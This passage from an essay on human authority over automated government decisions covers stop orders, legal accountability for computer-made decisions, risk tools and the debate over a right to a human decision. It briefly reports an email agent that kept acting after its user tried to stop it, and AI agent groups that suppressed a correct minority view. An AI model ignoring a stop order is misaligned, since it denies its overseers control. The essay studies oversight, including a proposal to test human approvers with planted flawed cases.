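3. check that the role allows this action, for this claim and this amount;
4. record the person, the role and the order.

The program ignores the conversation, so a persuasive message cannot change its decision. It must verify both the person's identity and their role. A team leader who moved to the parks department last week is still the same person, but she has lost the right to release claims. A shared login called "team leader" proves the role but doesn't show the office who used it.

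The office can demand less proof for a stop than for other orders. Any caseworker may halt the system, so the program could accept a stop from any staff member with a valid login. Even a verified order is useless if it cannot reach the system, as Summer Yue found when her email agent carried on despite her messages.

Agents can also disagree with each other. Seck cites a study by Gu and colleagues of 3,600 medical cases, in which groups of AI agents suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the data. If three agents assess a claim and two misread the payroll date in the same way, a majority vote will confirm the mistake. The office could instead send every split vote to a caseworker, but this would not catch errors that all three agents share, which Gu and colleagues also observed.

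### When the law asks who decided

If the software refuses the cleaner and nobody opens her claim, a court may have to decide who refused her. Several Australian statutes treat the computer's decision as an official's. Under section 495A of the Migration Act, a decision by a computer program that the minister has arranged to use counts as the minister's own. If the program was not working correctly, section 495B lets the minister substitute a different decision, but only one more favourable to the applicant.

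Without such a provision, an automated letter may turn out not to contain a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official had used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to tell a taxpayer he could settle his debt, including interest, by paying a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. The Federal Court held, by two to one, that nobody had decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires a mental process as well as an outward act. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought officials should not be able to disown something they had presented as a decision just because their thoughts did not match it.

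The majority's view can hurt a claimant in two ways. If the office sends the cleaner a grant by mistake, she cannot be sure she may spend the money. If it sends her an automated refusal, she may have trouble challenging it in a court that hears challenges only to "decisions". A statute that names a responsible official solves the problem of challenging a refusal.

However, naming an official does not ensure that anyone reviews the file. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme progressively removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

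Section 88(5) of the *Abgabenordnung*, Germany's general tax code, lets tax offices use automated risk management to decide which returns need a closer look. Officials must examine the cases the system flags and a sufficient random selection, and they must be able to pick any other case for a full check. The tax office must regularly review whether the system is meeting its aims.

An official who distrusts a return can therefore read it even if the system hasn't flagged it. The random checks can also uncover errors that both she and the system missed. But the law sets no percentage for them, so an understaffed office can argue about what "sufficient" means.

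Courts in common-law countries such as England and Australia also limit what a manager may order. If a statute gives an official discretion, she may follow a guideline but must remain willing to consider whether a case calls for an exception. A manager who told caseworkers never to depart from a risk score would probably break this rule. The rule does not apply where the statute leaves no discretion. If the law refuses benefits to everyone who earns more than €1,000 a month, a caseworker can correct a false wage but cannot waive the limit.

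In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a defendant's challenge to the use of a risk score in sentencing, according to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020). But the court held that the score "may not be considered as the determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who always followed the score would break that rule, though a defendant would find it hard to prove from a single sentencing decision.

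### Overriding every case by changing the tool

A manager who cannot lawfully order staff to ignore their own judgement may get much the same result by changing the software. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered the risk tool that advises its officers whether to detain people facing deportation, so that the tool could no longer recommend release. Hausman found that releases fell by half after the change, although officers could still release people.

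A change in a tool's recommendations can reduce the number of people released even if officers follow them at the same rate. Suppose a tool recommends release for 300 of 1,000 people and detention for the other 700, and officers follow 95 per cent of each kind of recommendation. They release 285 of the first group and 35 of the second, or 320 in all. If the tool then recommends detention for everyone and officers still follow 95 per cent of its recommendations, they release 50.

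The officers override 50 recommendations both before and after the change, so the override rate stays at 5 per cent while 270 more people go to detention. An auditor who read only the override records would see nothing unusual. Each file would show that the tool recommended detention and an officer with full authority agreed, but none would identify the person who altered the tool.

An agency should therefore treat such a change as a separate decision, with a named author, reasons and an estimate of how many cases will get a different result. It can make that estimate by running the old and new versions on last month's cases before it switches. In the example, the test would show 300 changed recommendations, and a lawyer could ask whether the law allows one official to change them all.

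The change must also come from someone with authority over the service. Engin and colleagues point out that a system can stay entirely within one country and still be controlled by the wrong level of government. For instance, Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for AI used in them. If a national ministry changed the software that a local benefits office had to use, the local council could have to answer for refusals it never chose.

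### Whether some decisions need a human author

In 1978 France forbade courts and public officials to base a decision about someone's conduct on an automatic profile of their personality. Huq finds that neither this law nor the 1995 EU directive that extended the idea had much practical effect. He also finds little evidence of why the EU's legislators wanted the rule. Article 22 of the GDPR later continued the rule, so people still disagree about what a human decision is supposed to protect.

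Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *The Non-Delegable Core* that, to protect democratic legitimacy, some functions of government must remain with people however capable machines become. They apply this to decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A citizen must be able to trace such a decision to a person who can be punished, removed or overruled. An office can inspect software and audit its results, but the software cannot bear responsibility for them.

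Engin and colleagues ask for more than a power to override. They want the person to be present in the act of deciding, and they do not accept remote supervision or later review. Their examples include a single welfare determination. Caseworkers who could open any of 10,000 claims but left most of them unopened would not meet this standard.

Greater accuracy would not satisfy them either. They expect it to make the problem worse, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for anyone to second-guess it and the greater the pressure to let it decide. They would also reject a second AI that checked the first, since it would lengthen the chain of authority without ending it in a person. They concede that software can be more consistent and easier to challenge than a bureaucracy, but reply that this improves what the system does without making anyone answerable for it.

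Another objection, harder to dismiss, is that people write the rules the software applies, so they may already have made the decision. Engin and colleagues reply that no rule written beforehand can settle the decisions they have in mind. Their reply works for a decision to remove a child from her parents, but less well for a benefit with a fixed income limit. Legislators chose the limit, voters can remove those legislators, and the software only has to compare two numbers. Refusing the benefit may affect a fundamental right, but a minister can answer for the refusal, just as ministers have always answered for decisions made by clerks they never met.

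Huq doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision at all. He examines four possible grounds for such a right against the state:

- people might decide more accurately;
- the person affected has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons;
- a machine might fail to reason or to treat her as an individual;
- machine decisions might harm society more widely.

He concludes that none of them justifies the right. On the last ground, he accepts that machine learning may give governments and large companies more power over everyone else, but he doubts that scattered individuals could correct this by each demanding a human decision. If the worry is automation bias, frequent audits may work better than waiting for people to complain.

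Insisting on human judgement can also do harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people decide where to dig, and found far fewer defective pipes.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He suggests that some welfare claimants might prefer dealing with a machine because they would feel less judged.

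Huq's proposal is weakest for someone whose case is an exception. He describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. A system can meet a high standard across thousands of applicants and still be wrong about her, so she needs a way to make someone review her file.

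The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that have an ethical component or lack a sound measure of what the machine should predict. He regards these as limits of the technology, while Engin and colleagues would keep their limit even if the technology improved. They differ most over welfare decisions, which Huq thinks machines could plausibly make.

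Other scholars divide along similar lines. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on Huq's article, suggests that people may come to prefer government decisions made by AI. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticize the argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement, because it neglects the emotional and moral side of judging a person. Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to strengthen human agency by other means as well. Philosophers may not settle the question, since Shany (2023) includes broad political support among the past justifications for new human rights.

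In a benefits office, whose word should prevail probably depends on the claim. Software could compare the cleaner's income with a fixed limit, provided she can quickly get a person to check the date of the wage. A caseworker should decide whether another claimant had good reason to leave her job after a manager harassed her, because that calls for judgement about people. A caseworker should also decide fraud accusations, even if the software is usually right, because the claimant may face punishment and ought to know who is accusing her.

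A caseworker's signature on an automated fraud finding would not prove that she had made the decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises this problem for companies that let AI agents do their research, where it remains unclear which important decisions are reserved for people. The paper proposes testing human approvers by giving them deliberately flawed proposals, and a benefits office could do the same with planted cases. If a caseworker signed 45 of 50 planted fraud findings that the evidence did not support, the software would be deciding those cases, even though she had signed them.
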